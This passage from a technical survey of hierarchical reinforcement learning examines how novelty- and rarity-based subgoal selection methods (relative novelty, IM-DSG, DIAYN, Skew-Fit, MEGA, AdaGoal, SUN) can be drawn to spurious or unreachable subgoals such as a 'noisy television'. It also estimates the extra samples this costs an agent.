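None of the three environments contained anything like a television, but the formula gives some idea of the effect one would have. If the picture is part of the state and visible from every cell, every state is new, so the ratio is always 1 and the method nominates no subgoals, not even real doorways. If the television is visible only from one corner, the last ordinary cell before the corner can qualify as a subgoal. No single picture comes up often enough to collect four high scores, but that cell does. Suppose the familiar cells have 16 visits each and the agent steps from that cell into view of the television and watches six new pictures. The average count from that cell onwards is (16 + 6)/7, or about 3.1, and the cell's score is about 2.3.

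Şimşek and Barto acknowledge that their definition applies only to discrete states and that they set its parameters by hand. The definition also ignores the task reward, which they regard as a strength because a doorway stays useful when the task changes. Klissarov and colleagues describe a general template for such methods. The agent applies a threshold to a novelty score, creates an option only if no existing option has the same subgoal, and repeats the search as scores fall with experience. The check for duplicates prevents the same doorway from becoming a subgoal twice, but when the agent sees a stream of pictures that all differ, each one can still become a new subgoal.

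### Outliers in stored experience

Relative novelty looks at the agent's latest path. Rafati and Noelle (2019), in *Efficient Exploration through Intrinsic Motivation Learning for Unsupervised Subgoal Discovery*, search its memory instead. Each entry records a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The method works as follows:

1. It finds the entries that differ strongly from the rest. The next state in each of these outliers becomes a subgoal, and the entry leaves the memory.
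2. It sorts the remaining entries into K clusters with K-means, a standard algorithm that groups similar items around K centres.
3. Each centre also becomes a subgoal, which the agent reaches by entering any state in the cluster.
4. A higher-level policy learns from the task reward which subgoal to pursue, and a lower-level policy learns to reach it.

*Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a longer paper by the same two researchers, lists three things that can make an entry an outlier: an unusually large reward, a large change in the state's features, and a state with low probability. Only the first is related to the task. A large change in features may mean that the agent has entered a new room, as in Montezuma's Revenge, where the whole screen changes, or that a television has changed its picture. An outlier detector is most vulnerable to rare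 noise, such as a television that the agent sees only occasionally. If the television is always in view, its changes are normal and do not stand out.

The main experiment used a grid of four rooms, with a reward of 10 for reaching a key and 40 for then reaching a lock. The agent solved the task in every episode after about 40,000 training episodes, while an ordinary learner collected the key and then stayed near it. The result was the same whether K was 4, 6 or 8. However, the detector looked for outliers in the rewards, so it found the key and the lock. The experiment therefore supports using states that have already given a reward as subgoals, but it provides almost no evidence about using states that are merely unusual. It also relied on a reward for picking up the key, which a truly sparse task would not provide.

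Clustering itself seems to have helped. Rafati and Noelle report that an agent choosing at random among the discovered subgoals visited 67% of the states in the rooms task, and that coverage rose to 100% once the higher-level policy was learning too. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the method ended with 11 subgoals, including the key, the doors, the ladders and the rope. After about two million steps, the agent regularly chose the ones that led to the full score of 400. However, the agent's first practice targets came from an edge detector, which the researchers used because edges suggest objects and empty regions make poor subgoals. They had thus largely excluded the empty corner by hand before learning began.

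*Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* considers bad outliers, such as states with a large penalty, and says the higher-level policy should learn to avoid them as long as they "do not greatly outnumber others". This is reasonable for penalties, which are visible in the reward, but less reassuring for noise. K limits the number of cluster centres, but the algorithm sets no limit on the number of outliers, so a source of endless unusual observations could break the condition. The higher-level policy also has nothing to learn from until the first reward.

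### The most novel state of a run

Intrinsically Motivated Deep Skill Graphs (IM-DSG) uses a novelty bonus directly to choose candidate subgoals. Bagaria, de Mello Koch and colleagues designed it for agents that see only images (*Intrinsically Motivated Discovery of Temporally Abstract Graph-based Models of the World*, 2025). The agent builds a graph whose nodes are subgoals and whose links are skills that take it from one subgoal to another. An older version extended the graph towards randomly drawn states, which requires a way to sample valid states and a measure of distance between them. Neither is usually available for images.

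The new version extends the graph like this:

1. The agent picks an existing node to explore from, favouring nodes that promise more novelty and task reward.
2. It plans a route through the graph and follows it to that node.
3. From there it explores until the episode ends, using a policy trained on the task reward plus 0.01 times the novelty bonus.
4. It finds the state in this exploration run with the highest novelty bonus.
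5. If that bonus exceeds the running mean of all bonuses so far by more than one standard deviation, the state becomes a new target. Otherwise the agent adds nothing.
6. It turns the target into a test. The agent has reached the subgoal when the correlation between the current image and the target image is above 0.5.

The bonus b(s) is 1/√N, where a neural network called a coin flip network estimates the visit count N. If μ is the running mean and σ the running standard deviation, the rule for a run is

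target = the state with the largest b(s), provided that this b(s) > μ + σ.

The task reward affects where the run starts and goes, but not which of its states the agent picks as a subgoal. If a run passes through the cell containing the key and then reaches an obscure corner with a higher bonus, the agent picks the corner.

The threshold is less strict than it may appear. If bonuses followed a bell curve, about one state in six would exceed the mean by a standard deviation, and the highest of 50 independent states would do so 99.98% of the time. Real bonuses don't follow a bell curve, because they shrink as the agent explores, while μ and σ cover its whole lifetime. Familiar states therefore become less likely to pass as training goes on, but random pictures whose estimated counts are still close to 1 do not. As a result, the threshold screens out runs through familiar states but does little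 to exclude new noise.

### Why a maximum favours noise

Taking the highest bonus of a run makes matters worse, because a single noisy state is enough to decide the outcome. The size of the effect is easy to calculate under simple assumptions. Suppose that:

- 5% of the states the agent visits show fresh noise
- each step is independent of the others
- a noisy state always has a higher bonus than any other state in the run, and always passes the threshold.

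A run of 50 steps then avoids nominating noise only if all 50 states are ordinary, which happens with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The other 92% or so of runs nominate noise. Picking a state from the run at random would nominate noise 5% of the time, so taking the maximum multiplies the share of noise by about 18.

This calculation is an illustration, not a measurement of any agent. The table repeats it for other shares of noise and longer runs. The run lengths match the longest episodes in the IM-DSG test environments. An actual exploration run would be somewhat shorter because the agent first has to travel to its starting node.

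| Share of visited states with noise | 50 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 1% | 39% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Exploring for longer should help an agent find the key, but it also gives noise more chances to be nominated as a subgoal. With 1,000 steps of exploration, noise that appears once in a thousand steps still accounts for most of the nominations.

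The independence assumption is the most doubtful. An agent at a television usually sees several pictures in a row, so noisy states come in clumps. If they came in blocks of ten steps, a 50-step run would contain five blocks, and the chance of nominating noise would fall to 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. But the agent seeks novelty when it explores, so it may spend far more than 5% of its time at the television, which would raise the chance.

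The assumption that noise always ranks first is too strong early in training, when much of the environment is equally new. It is more plausible later, when ordinary states have lost their bonuses but the pictures still have theirs. Whether the pictures keep their bonuses depends on the network that estimates the counts, just as a pseudocount depends on its density model.

The number of nodes that noise creates also depends on the test for reaching a target. If the noise covers a small part of the screen, two images that differ only in the noise may still correlate above 0.5, so one node can represent every picture on the television. If the noise fills the screen, two random images have a correlation near zero, so each picture can become a separate node that the agent will almost certainly never reach again. The agent must also work out how each new node links to the others.

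Like IM-DSG, one version of the method in *Strict Subgoal Execution* (2025) takes a maximum. It draws its novel subgoals from the region where random network distillation has the highest error. Taking the maximum over regions gives a single odd picture less influence if each region pools many observations, but it still sends the agent to whichever region keeps the largest error. Relative novelty is much less sensitive to odd pictures because it needs at least four high scores for the same state, which a picture seen only once cannot provide.

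### How the skill graphs performed

IM-DSG performed better than this argument might suggest. Bagaria and colleagues compared it with two agents without a graph: R2D2, a standard learner with a recurrent network, and the same learner with the coin flip network's novelty bonus. They tested the agents on two grid worlds with keys and locked doors, an image-based version of the taxi task, and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes into place. Averaged over five random seeds, IM-DSG learned faster than both. The agent with the bonus used the same measure of novelty, so nominating subgoals by novelty at least did not prevent a clear gain.

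The subgoals also looked sensible. In KeyCorridor, the harder grid world, the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a room and pick up a ball. In its plans, the agent favoured the corridor and the rooms where it might find the key until it had it, and then the path to the ball. In one Sokoban episode, the agent first used its skills to put two of the three boxes in place, then explored from there and solved the puzzle. The task reward probably helped to choose that subgoal, because the game gives a reward for each box and a purely novel arrangement of boxes would have been a much less useful starting point.

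Planning accounts for an important part of the gain. With planning switched off, IM-DSG failed to solve KeyCorridor within the same training budget, even though it still used novel subgoals and hindsight relabelling. No experiment kept the planner and changed the nomination rule, for example by nominating a random state from each run, so it remains unclear how much choosing the most novel state contributed.

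A fifth environment, a pinball maze, tested whether the graph was useful for more than one task. After 50 million frames of training towards a single goal, the agent received 10,000 new goal positions. It reached more of them than an agent trained with hindsight relabelling alone, which had explored less of the maze.

None of the descriptions of the five environments mentions a random distractor. The doors, boxes, passengers and balls are all things the agent can act on, so the tests contained almost nothing for the maximum to amplify. Joseph and colleagues have already built a suitable test, a version of KeyCorridor with a recolouring floor, but they used it to compare exploration bonuses, not subgoal generators. Until someone runs IM-DSG on that task, its results are good evidence that nominating the most novel state works in clean environments, but they don't show whether it works in noisy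 ones.

Bagaria and colleagues note that because the target is a whole image, each skill is trained to control everything in it at once, which may be unnecessary or even impossible. This limitation is directly relevant to the television. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026) replaces the whole image with a test on selected features. One of its subgoals checks only whether the player is in a certain part of the screen, so it applies in many different rooms. The method had the best final performance in all three environments tested. It also beat a version that found and trained subgoals in the same way but compared every pixel of the image, so the advantage came from the test rather than from nominating better subgoals.

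### Skills that a classifier can tell apart

Diversity objectives can produce subgoals without starting from a novel state. The agent learns a fixed number of skills together and is rewarded for making them distinguishable. Each skill comes to visit its own set of states, and a higher-level policy can then choose among the skills as if those sets were subgoals.

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, gave the best-known version. At the start of each episode the agent draws a skill z at random and follows it throughout. A classifier q looks at each visited state s and estimates which skill the agent is following. The reward is

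r = log q(z | s) − log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of drawing that skill. With ten equally likely skills, a classifier that can only guess gives a reward of log(1/10) − log(1/10) = 0. A classifier that is certain of the right answer gives log 10, about 2.3, which is the maximum. The objective also favours random actions within each skill. Skills that occupy neighbouring cells then tend to wander into each other's territory and lose reward, which pushes them apart.

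This objective does not reward random noise the way a novelty bonus does. The television shows the same mixture of pictures whichever skill the agent follows, so a picture gives the classifier no information about the skill and earns zero reward. But if the agent can choose from a fixed set of channels, ten skills could each put it in front of the screen with a different channel on, and all earn the maximum reward. The objective therefore tends to avoid subgoals the agent cannot control, but it does not filter out irrelevant ones.

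Eysenbach and colleagues show that in a simple grid world, the best set of skills divides the cells evenly. Ten skills would split the room with the key into ten patches of equal size, and the key would be one cell in one of them. The preference for random actions adds a mild bias towards short borders between patches, so the borders tend to fall at bottlenecks. This is useful because it separates one side of a doorway from the other, but it depends on the shape of the environment and not on the task.

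The reward also stops increasing once the classifier is certain, so a skill gains nothing from going further or doing something more interesting. The 2018 paper warns that a slight difference between states can make skills distinguishable without making them meaningfully different. Later work has found this problem in practice. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026) cites reports of redundant skills, or skills confined to a small area, when states have many dimensions. *COLLIE* (2026) notes that such objectives do not encourage exploration and may produce static behaviour.

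There is also good evidence that skills learned without any task reward can be useful. Such skills solved some standard control problems outright, including MountainCar. A higher-level policy that chose among the skills also learned two harder tasks. It made a simulated cheetah jump hurdles and a four-legged robot visit five waypoints in order, rewarded only at each waypoint. This approach outperformed three learners without a hierarchy, including one with an exploration bonus.

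In the same experiments, the robot learned to walk along many kinds of curve but never in a straight line, and some of the cheetah's skills were ways of falling over. Performance on the waypoints improved when the classifier was given only the robot's centre of mass, so that skills had to differ in where the robot went rather than in how it held its legs. Like choosing what to count, choosing this input required someone to know what mattered for the task.

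Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* that adding the task reward to the diversity reward creates two new problems for robots that learn to handle objects. The combined reward is the task reward plus β times the diversity reward. Since the robot can raise the total by being distinctive in any way, its policies may learn to reach for different targets that are all wrong. The equivalent in the grid world would be three skills that each reliably go to a different empty corner.

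The diversity reward also penalizes exploration. In a familiar state that identifies the skill, the robot earns up to log K per step, where K is the number of skills. In a state the robot has never visited, the classifier has no data, so its estimate should fall back to p(z) and the diversity reward should drop to zero. With three skills and 50 steps, the robot could lose as much as 50 × log 3, or about 55, by leaving familiar states. If the reward for success is 1, β would have to be below about 0.018 for a successful trip through unknown states to be worthwhile, and the robot would first have to find such a trip by chance.

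Both points rest on argument rather than measurement. Yang and colleagues did not run any skill-discovery method for comparison because, they say, such methods typically succeed less often at the task. The second point also depends on the classifier becoming uncertain in new states, but a neural network may produce a confident prediction there. If that prediction happened to favour the current skill, the robot would be rewarded for exploring.

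Their own method looks for diversity only among successful attempts. It sorts human demonstrations into distinct patterns, trains the robot to imitate each pattern, and then improves each one using the task reward alone. In one task, the robot learned to fit a book into a holder by turning it either clockwise or anticlockwise, and both ways worked. Two larger robot-control models also did better on later tasks when trained on data from this method than on data from ordinary reinforcement learning. One succeeded 16.5% of the time instead of 13.5%, and the other 16.7% instead of 9.4%. The method uses human demonstrations in place of the set of successful attempts, which an agent with a sparse reward and no human help does not have.

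## How rare subgoals come to dominate practice

Many agents choose among candidate subgoals by rarity, favouring those they have reached least often. This makes sense because an agent has little left to learn about a cell it has reached a thousand times, while a rarely reached cell may border on places it has never seen. But a subgoal can also be rare because the agent cannot reach it at will. With practice, the agent reaches useful subgoals more often while spurious ones stay rare, so some rarity-based rules increasingly favour spurious subgoals.

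### Inverse-count sampling

If N(g) is the number of times the agent has achieved goal g, inverse-count sampling picks g with probability

P(g) = N(g)⁻ᵏ / Σ N(h)⁻ᵏ,

where the sum runs over all candidates h. The exponent k sets how strongly the rule favours rare goals. With k = 0, all candidates are equally likely. With k = 1, a goal achieved 100 times has a hundredth of the weight of a goal achieved once. With k = ½, it has a tenth, just as in the 1/√N novelty bonus. The rule assumes that goals repeat, so that the agent can count them, and that the agent has achieved each candidate at least once.

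The effect also depends on where the agent samples its goals from. In a list of distinct goals, each goal appears once, so the weights favour rare goals. In a memory of past experience, a goal achieved 100 times appears 100 times, so a weight of 1/N only cancels the repetition and makes every distinct goal equally likely.

### Skew-Fit and the uniform goal distribution

Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2020), in *Skew-Fit*, aim for exactly this even spread. Their agent often sees only camera images, so it has no list of valid goals to draw from. It learns one in rounds:

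1. The agent draws goals from a generative model, which is a network that produces new examples resembling its training data, and tries to reach them.
2. It collects the states where these attempts end.
3. It gives each collected state s the weight q(s)^α, where q(s) is the probability the current model assigns to s and α lies between −1 and 0.
4. It trains the next generative model on states resampled according to these weights.

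The resampled distribution is

p(s) = q(s)^α / Σ q(sₙ)^α,

with the sum running over the collected states. At α = 0 the weights do nothing, and at α = −1 they cancel the differences in frequency completely, provided the model's probabilities are right. Values in between spread the goals more slowly but depend less on an inaccurate model. The model does not need to be exact. As long as the states it considers likely tend to be those the agent often visits, some small negative α will increase the spread.

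Pong and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the goals converge to a uniform distribution over all valid states. The proof assumes that the goal space is the same as the state space and has a finite volume. It also assumes that the agent has some chance of ending up in every valid state, and that the states it ends up in are at least as spread out as its goals. Acting partly at random can give the agent a chance of reaching every state if each state is reachable from every other. This requirement excludes environments with sealed rooms or traps, but allows ones with a television.

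Suppose a grid has 100 cells, and 10 of them are in view of a television that shows 1,000 different pictures at random. If the picture is part of the state, each of those 10 cells accounts for 1,000 states and each of the other 90 accounts for one. The grid then has 10,090 states, and 10,000 of them are in view of the television. If the agent chooses goals uniformly over states, 99.1% of its goals are in 10% of the cells. If the key is in one of the other 90 cells, the agent aims for it on average once in 10,090 attempts, compared with once in 100 if it chose uniformly over cells.

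As with novelty bonuses, this bias depends on where the agent can see the television. If the agent could see it from all 100 cells, each cell would come up equally often under the uniform distribution.

Skew-Fit's full objective does not favour the television in this way. The objective is the mutual information between the goal G and the final state S, which measures how much the place where the agent ends up reveals about where it was trying to go:

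I(S; G) = H(G) − H(G | S).

H(G) is the entropy of the goals, and H(G | S) is the uncertainty about the goal that remains once the final state is known. The method increases H(G) by choosing diverse goals and reduces H(G | S) by training the policy to reach them. When the goals are pictures on a television, training can't reduce H(G | S), because no action makes a chosen picture appear.

Suppose the agent in the 100-cell grid always reaches the right cell but finds a random picture there. If goals are spread evenly over all 10,090 states, the mutual information is about 2.4 in natural logarithms. If they are spread evenly over the 100 cells, whatever the picture, it is log 100, about 4.6. Making the goals as diverse as possible therefore yields only about half the mutual information the agent could have had.

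The same method works well when rare states are also useful. A real robot arm using Skew-Fit learned to open a door from camera images in about five hours, without a hand-designed reward. Open doors were rare in the robot's experience, so Skew-Fit's more diverse goals made it practise the intended task more often than unweighted goals did.

### MEGA and the rarest achievable goal

Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, favour rarity more strongly. Their method, MEGA, draws 100 candidates from the goals the agent has already achieved, discards those that seem out of reach, and picks the rarest of the rest:

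chosen goal = the candidate g with the smallest p(g), provided that Q(g) ≥ c.

Here p(g) is the estimated density of past achievements around g, Q(g) is the agent's estimate of how well it would do if it pursued g, and c is a cutoff.

The rule comes from finding the goal that would most increase the entropy of the agent's achieved goals. One more visit to a goal with probability p(g) changes the entropy roughly in proportion to −log p(g) − 1, so the rarest goal adds the most. This assumes that the agent reaches the goal it chose. If it fails, it adds some other state to its memory, and the entropy may rise only slightly or even fall.

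The cutoff is meant to keep that assumption roughly true. The agent receives −1 for each step until it reaches the goal, so Q(g) is approximately minus the number of steps required. The cutoff starts at −3, which admits only goals within about three steps. If the agent reaches its goal in more than 70% of the last ten episodes, the cutoff falls by 1 and admits harder goals. If it succeeds in fewer than 30%, the cutoff rises by 1. Pitis and colleagues found that the cutoff usually made little difference but helped considerably in some cases, such as when they added the distant task goal to the candidates.

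In a 10 × 10 maze, a MEGA agent reached the target area after about 100,000 steps (2,000 episodes of 50 steps each). Agents using the competing selection rules did not solve the maze within a million steps. One of these rules sampled goals in proportion to 1/p(g), much like Skew-Fit with α = −1. Its agent explored slowly because most of the sampled goals lay inside the region it had already explored, whereas MEGA's goals lay at the edge. Strongly favouring rare goals can therefore work better than spreading goals evenly.

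All of this relies on a well-chosen goal space. In the mazes, a goal is a pair of coordinates, and in the robot tasks it is the position of one or two blocks. A television could not affect which goals are selected because its picture would not be part of any goal. Pitis and colleagues suspect that a major reason for MEGA's success is that these goal spaces were directly relevant to the tasks.

Spurious goals still appeared in one task, where a robot arm has to stack two blocks on a table that has no rim. When the arm knocks a block onto the floor, the block's new position enters the memory as an achieved goal. The position is rare, and the arm can hardly get a block there again on purpose. After about five million steps, the MEGA agent's performance on the task began to decline, which Pitis and colleagues attribute to the agent pursuing goals off the table. The cutoff was active throughout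 but did not prevent the decline. A version that gradually switched to the task's own goals remained stable.

The agent's success rate is a poor measure of how many of its goals were spurious. In the block tasks, MEGA reached about half of its chosen goals, but it adjusts the cutoff to keep that rate between 30% and 70%. An agent that drew goals from its memory without weighting succeeded almost every time, even in the stacking task, because it mostly chose goals it had already mastered.

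### How the shares change with practice

As a second example, suppose an agent has 100 candidate subgoals, of which ten are useful and 90 are spurious, and it has achieved each once. Inverse-count sampling gives all 100 the same weight, so the agent picks a spurious one 90% of the time.

Later, the agent has achieved each useful goal 100 times and each spurious goal only once. With weights of 1/√N, each useful goal now has a weight of 0.1 and each spurious goal a weight of 1. The useful goals' weights add up to 1 and the spurious goals' to 90, so the spurious share has risen to 90/91, or 98.9%. The useful goals' share has fallen from 10% to 1.1%, so the agent now practises them about a ninth as often.

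The other rules give very different results for the same history. The agent's memory contains 1,090 achievements, 1,000 useful and 90 spurious. The table assumes that the agent knows all frequencies exactly and that MEGA's cutoff rejects nothing.

| Selection rule | Spurious share of picks |
|---|---|
| Draw from memory, no weighting | 8.3% |
| Skew-Fit, α = −½ | 47.4% |
| Skew-Fit, α = −1 | 90.0% |
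| List of distinct goals, weight 1/√N | 98.9% |
| List of distinct goals, weight 1/N | 99.9% |
| MEGA, rarest of 100 draws from memory | 99.98% |

MEGA comes last because a single spurious candidate among its 100 draws is enough for it to pick a spurious subgoal, and the chance of drawing none is about 1 in 5,500. Nominating the most novel state of a run has the same problem, but MEGA takes the maximum over a memory that covers all of training.

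Skew-Fit with α = −1 gives every distinct goal the same chance, so the spurious share stays at 90% however often the agent practises the useful goals. With α = −½, the spurious share falls as useful achievements fill the memory. Milder weighting therefore offers some protection, but it sends the agent to familiar goals more often. The protection also depends on the number of spurious goals staying at 90. A television keeps adding new ones, and once there are 990, Skew-Fit with α = −1 picks a spurious goal 99% of the time.

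### The feedback loop

The spurious share rises because the rule adjusts a goal's weight after success but not after failure. When the agent reaches a useful goal, N(g) goes up and the goal's weight goes down. When it fails to reach a spurious goal, N(g) and the goal's weight stay the same. Each success on another goal therefore increases the spurious goal's relative weight.

Failed attempts can also strengthen the loop. An agent that tries to reach one particular picture walks to the television and sees other pictures on the way, each of which enters the memory as a new rare goal. An agent that tries to reach a cell behind a wall keeps visiting the cells on its own side, which lowers their weight further. Hindsight relabelling doesn't stop this, because it teaches the agent how to reach the states where it ended up but doesn't change the count of the goal it missed.

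The same persistence is useful when a goal is difficult but possible. An agent that keeps trying to carry the key to the door will eventually succeed, and the goal's weight will then fall as it should. But before that first deliberate success, a difficult goal and an impossible one can have the same count. To tell them apart, the agent needs to record or estimate how its attempts turn out, because a count of achievements doesn't include that information.

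### AdaGoal and learning from failure

AdaGoal is a selection rule that does use failed attempts. Tarbouriech, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration*, designed it for an agent that has to learn to reach every state within a chosen distance of its starting point. In environments small enough to store in a table, the rule is

chosen goal = the g with the largest E(g), provided that D(g) ≤ L.

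E(g) bounds the error in what the agent knows about reaching g. D(g) is an optimistic estimate of the average number of steps to g, and L is the chosen distance. At the start, D(g) is 1 for every goal except the starting state, so even impossible goals pass the test. The estimate for an impossible goal rises as the agent gathers experience, and once it exceeds L, the agent stops choosing that goal. Repeated failure therefore eventually ends the loop. Tarbouriech and colleagues compared this rule with selection by rarity in a two-room grid. Selection by rarity kept choosing hard-to-reach states and wasted samples on them.

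If the agent can return to the start at any time, the tabular rule is guaranteed to need at most about L³SA/ε² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and ε is the permitted error. No method can do much better in the worst case.

The guarantee also covers the television, but it is much weaker there. A particular picture out of 1,000 takes about 1,000 steps to appear on average, so with L = 50 the agent should eventually discard it. But S counts every combination of cell and picture, so the 100-cell grid has 10,090 states instead of 100, which raises the bound about a hundredfold. The actual figure may be much lower, because the bound describes the worst case.

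Such a table isn't feasible in large environments, so the version of AdaGoal for neural networks trains several value networks and picks the goal on which their estimates differ most. This version has no explicit limit on distance, but Tarbouriech and colleagues argue that disagreement makes up for this. The networks should all give an easy goal a high value and an impossible one a low value, so they should disagree most about goals of intermediate difficulty.

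### How often agents choose unreachable goals

*SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often different rules choose unreachable goals in two grid worlds, repeating each experiment with 20 random seeds. A goal counted as unreachable if the agent could not get there from its current position, so the same tile could be reachable in one episode and unreachable in the next.

The first world, ThreeRoom, has three unconnected rooms. The agent starts in the first room in 47.5% of episodes, in the second in 47.5%, and in the third in 5%. If the rooms are equally large and the agent covers each one evenly, a tile in the third room gets about a tenth as many visits as a tile elsewhere. An agent that always picks the least visited tile will therefore always aim for the third room, which it can't reach in 95% of episodes. If it picked tiles at random, it would choose an unreachable one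 only two thirds of the time.

The feedback loop cannot correct itself in this world because the agent visits the third room only in episodes that start there, so the room stays rare however often the agent aims for it. Drawing candidates from memory doesn't help much either. About 5% of the memory comes from the third room, so a batch of 100 candidates will contain at least one of its tiles more than 99% of the time.

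In the second world, FourRoomStuck, goals become unreachable during an episode. One of the four rooms is a trap that the agent can enter but not leave, and the tiles above its entrance move the agent at random half the time. An agent that chose a sensible goal at the start may fall into the trap and spend the rest of the 200-step episode trying to reach a goal it no longer can.

In both worlds, agents that used AdaGoal often selected unreachable goals. Agents that used SUN, which multiplies novelty by an estimate of reachability, could select them early in training, when the estimates were poor, but learned never to do so. Yang and colleagues report that SUN failed in the grid worlds when they removed the reachability estimate and the agent chose by novelty alone.

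The comparison with novelty alone is more informative because it isolates the reachability factor. AdaGoal differs from SUN in how it measures novelty and how often it can change its goal, among other things. The experiments also used the neural-network version of AdaGoal, so they do not contradict the guarantee for the tabular version. They do cast doubt on the idea that disagreement can replace the distance limit. Yang and colleagues explain that disagreement about an unreachable goal disappears only after enough failures for every network to learn that the goal is out of reach, and each failure uses up an episode. In ThreeRoom, every method except AdaGoal chose the third room less often than the other rooms.

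DISCOVER, the directed method from 2025, had the opposite weakness. The experiments used an undirected version that adds an estimate of reachability to the networks' disagreement. It reached a large share of its chosen goals from the beginning, but many were close to the starting position, and the agent learned little from them. In ThreeRoom, it spent most of its time moving at random after reaching its goal and spread its visits less evenly than SUN. Choosing goals that are easy to reach is therefore not enough for good selection.

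Novelty alone worked well as a rule in MountainCar, where the agent could always reach the goals it selected. Neither grid world contained a television or any other source of random observations, so the measured rates apply to unreachable goals and not to noise. Both worlds also have few enough states for exact counts. With images, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, counts become nearly uniform. An agent that uses such counts to draw goals from its memory would choose the television roughly in proportion to the time it had already spent watching it.

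## What spurious subgoals cost in samples

When an agent picks spurious subgoals 99% of the time, the harm depends on what it learns from attempting them. Some attempts set back other learning, while others happen to be useful practice. A long list of subgoals also causes problems of its own, even if the agent rarely picks the useless ones.

### Wasted episodes

Suppose the agent needs n steps of useful practice to learn the task, and a share f of its steps teaches it nothing. Out of T steps, only (1 − f)T are useful, so the total it needs is

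T = n / (1 − f).

If an agent wastes half of its practice on spurious subgoals, it needs twice as many steps to learn. It needs ten times as many if it wastes 90%, and a hundred times as many if it wastes 99%. Raising the waste from 10% to 20% adds an eighth to the total, while raising it from 90% to 95% doubles it. In the coarse map of the grid world, six of the ten subgoals were spurious, so splitting practice evenly multiplies the total by 2.5. Spending 90% of the steps on those six, which is 1.5 times their even share, multiplies it by 10, four times the total for an even split.

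The share f is a share of steps, but a selection rule determines how often the agent picks each subgoal. The two can differ widely because a successful attempt usually ends early, whereas a failed one runs until the time limit. Suppose a useful attempt takes 10 steps, a failed one takes 50, and the agent picks each kind half the time. Then 83% of its steps go to failures, and it needs six times as many steps as it would without them, although the share of picks suggests only twice as many. An empty corner three steps away wastes much less than its share of picks suggests, because the agent reaches it quickly.

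The formula assumes that practice on a spurious subgoal is worth nothing. Let v be the value of such a step compared with a useful one. The total becomes

T = n / ((1 − f) + vf).

When v is negative, practicing spurious subgoals undoes some of what the agent has learned. The table shows how many times more steps the agent needs with spurious subgoals than without them.

| Share of steps on spurious subgoals | v = −0.1 | v = 0 | v = 0.1 | v = 0.5 |
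|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 99% | never learns | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |

At high shares, a small change in v matters more than anything else. No experiment described here measures v directly, but several suggest whether it is positive or negative.

### Impossible goals in ScienceWorld

In *A Song of Ice and Fire*, Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gave an agent mostly impossible goals, and it did almost as well as usual. They used the kitchen of ScienceWorld, a text game about household science in which the agent often has 800 or more valid actions. Each goal was a phrase that should appear in the description of the room, such as "a substance called water". The researchers cared about 14 goals, and the hardest involved freezing or boiling water.

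One agent drew its goals evenly from these 14 goals and 100 nonsense goals that each named a made-up substance, so about 88% of its picks were impossible. If those attempts had taught it nothing, it would have needed at least eight times as much practice. After 800,000 steps it scored 67.7 on average, compared with 71.9 for the standard agent, which chose among goals it had already achieved. With ten runs each and a spread of about 16 points, the difference could easily be due to chance. On the hard goals they scored 42.0 and 50.5 respectively, but these scores varied even more.

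The likely explanation is hindsight relabelling. An unfamiliar goal still changes what the agent does, so it ends up trying different things. After each episode, a helper program listed which of the 14 real goals had come true along the way, and the agent trained on those. The easier ones come up often enough by accident. An agent acting at random for 800,000 steps had water in the room 473 times, though it never achieved a hard goal. Another agent pursued only the 14 real goals but had no relabelling, and it scored just 4.2. (It also stored its experience differently, so relabelling may not account for the whole gap.)

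This is good evidence that v can be well above zero, but it doesn't show that the nonsense goals helped. Testing that would require an agent that had relabelling and drew only from the 14 real goals, and there was no such agent. The scores also come from the end of training, so they may not reflect a slower start.

In the same study, one version of the agent failed completely even though every goal involved was possible. Its helper program listed everything the agent had achieved, including containers inside other containers. The agent collected about 50,000 goals and was still scoring zero when the researchers stopped it at 400,000 steps. It sampled training goals evenly from its memory, so the 14 that mattered supplied roughly 0.03% of its training examples. The nonsense goals never came true, so they used up time in the game but did not fill its memory in this way.

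The waste formula therefore applies to training examples as well as steps, because relabelling can waste examples on irrelevant achievements. Easy goals also crowded out harder ones among the 14 real goals. When the agent replayed each goal in proportion to how much experience it had stored for that goal, the score fell from 71.9 to 50.3.

Better goal selection still helped. An agent that favoured goals of intermediate difficulty and kept exploring after each attempt scored 87.3, while one that explored the same way without this preference scored 77.8.

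### More subgoals, more links

An agent that plans a route through its subgoals has to know which ones it can reach from which others. A route may work in only one direction, so n subgoals give n(n − 1) ordered pairs to test. If the agent tests each pair with ten attempts of 50 steps, it needs 190,000 steps for 20 subgoals (380 pairs) and almost 20 million for 200 subgoals (39,800 pairs).

Suppose 180 of the 200 subgoals are spurious. Only 380 of the 39,800 pairs join two useful subgoals, so about 99% of pairs include at least one spurious subgoal. The agent can avoid most of these tests by testing only nearby pairs. If each subgoal has five neighbours, the agent needs 1,000 tests. But this requires a measure of distance between subgoals, which the agent often lacks for images.

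Each subgoal with its own option also gives the agent one more choice of what to do next. Suppose the agent has four ordinary moves and k options, and the task requires three particular choices in a row. An agent choosing at random succeeds on average once in (4 + k)³ attempts, which is about 14,000 with 20 options and 8.5 million with 200. Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model*, where learners without a model of the environment need more and more samples as they acquire options.

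AgentOWL learns to predict what each option will achieve and rules out unpromising ones before trying them. The tests used three Atari games with sparse rewards, with lists of objects as input instead of pixels. AgentOWL mastered more skills than a similar learner without the predictive model. It also mastered more skills than two learners without options, although those two were ahead early in training.

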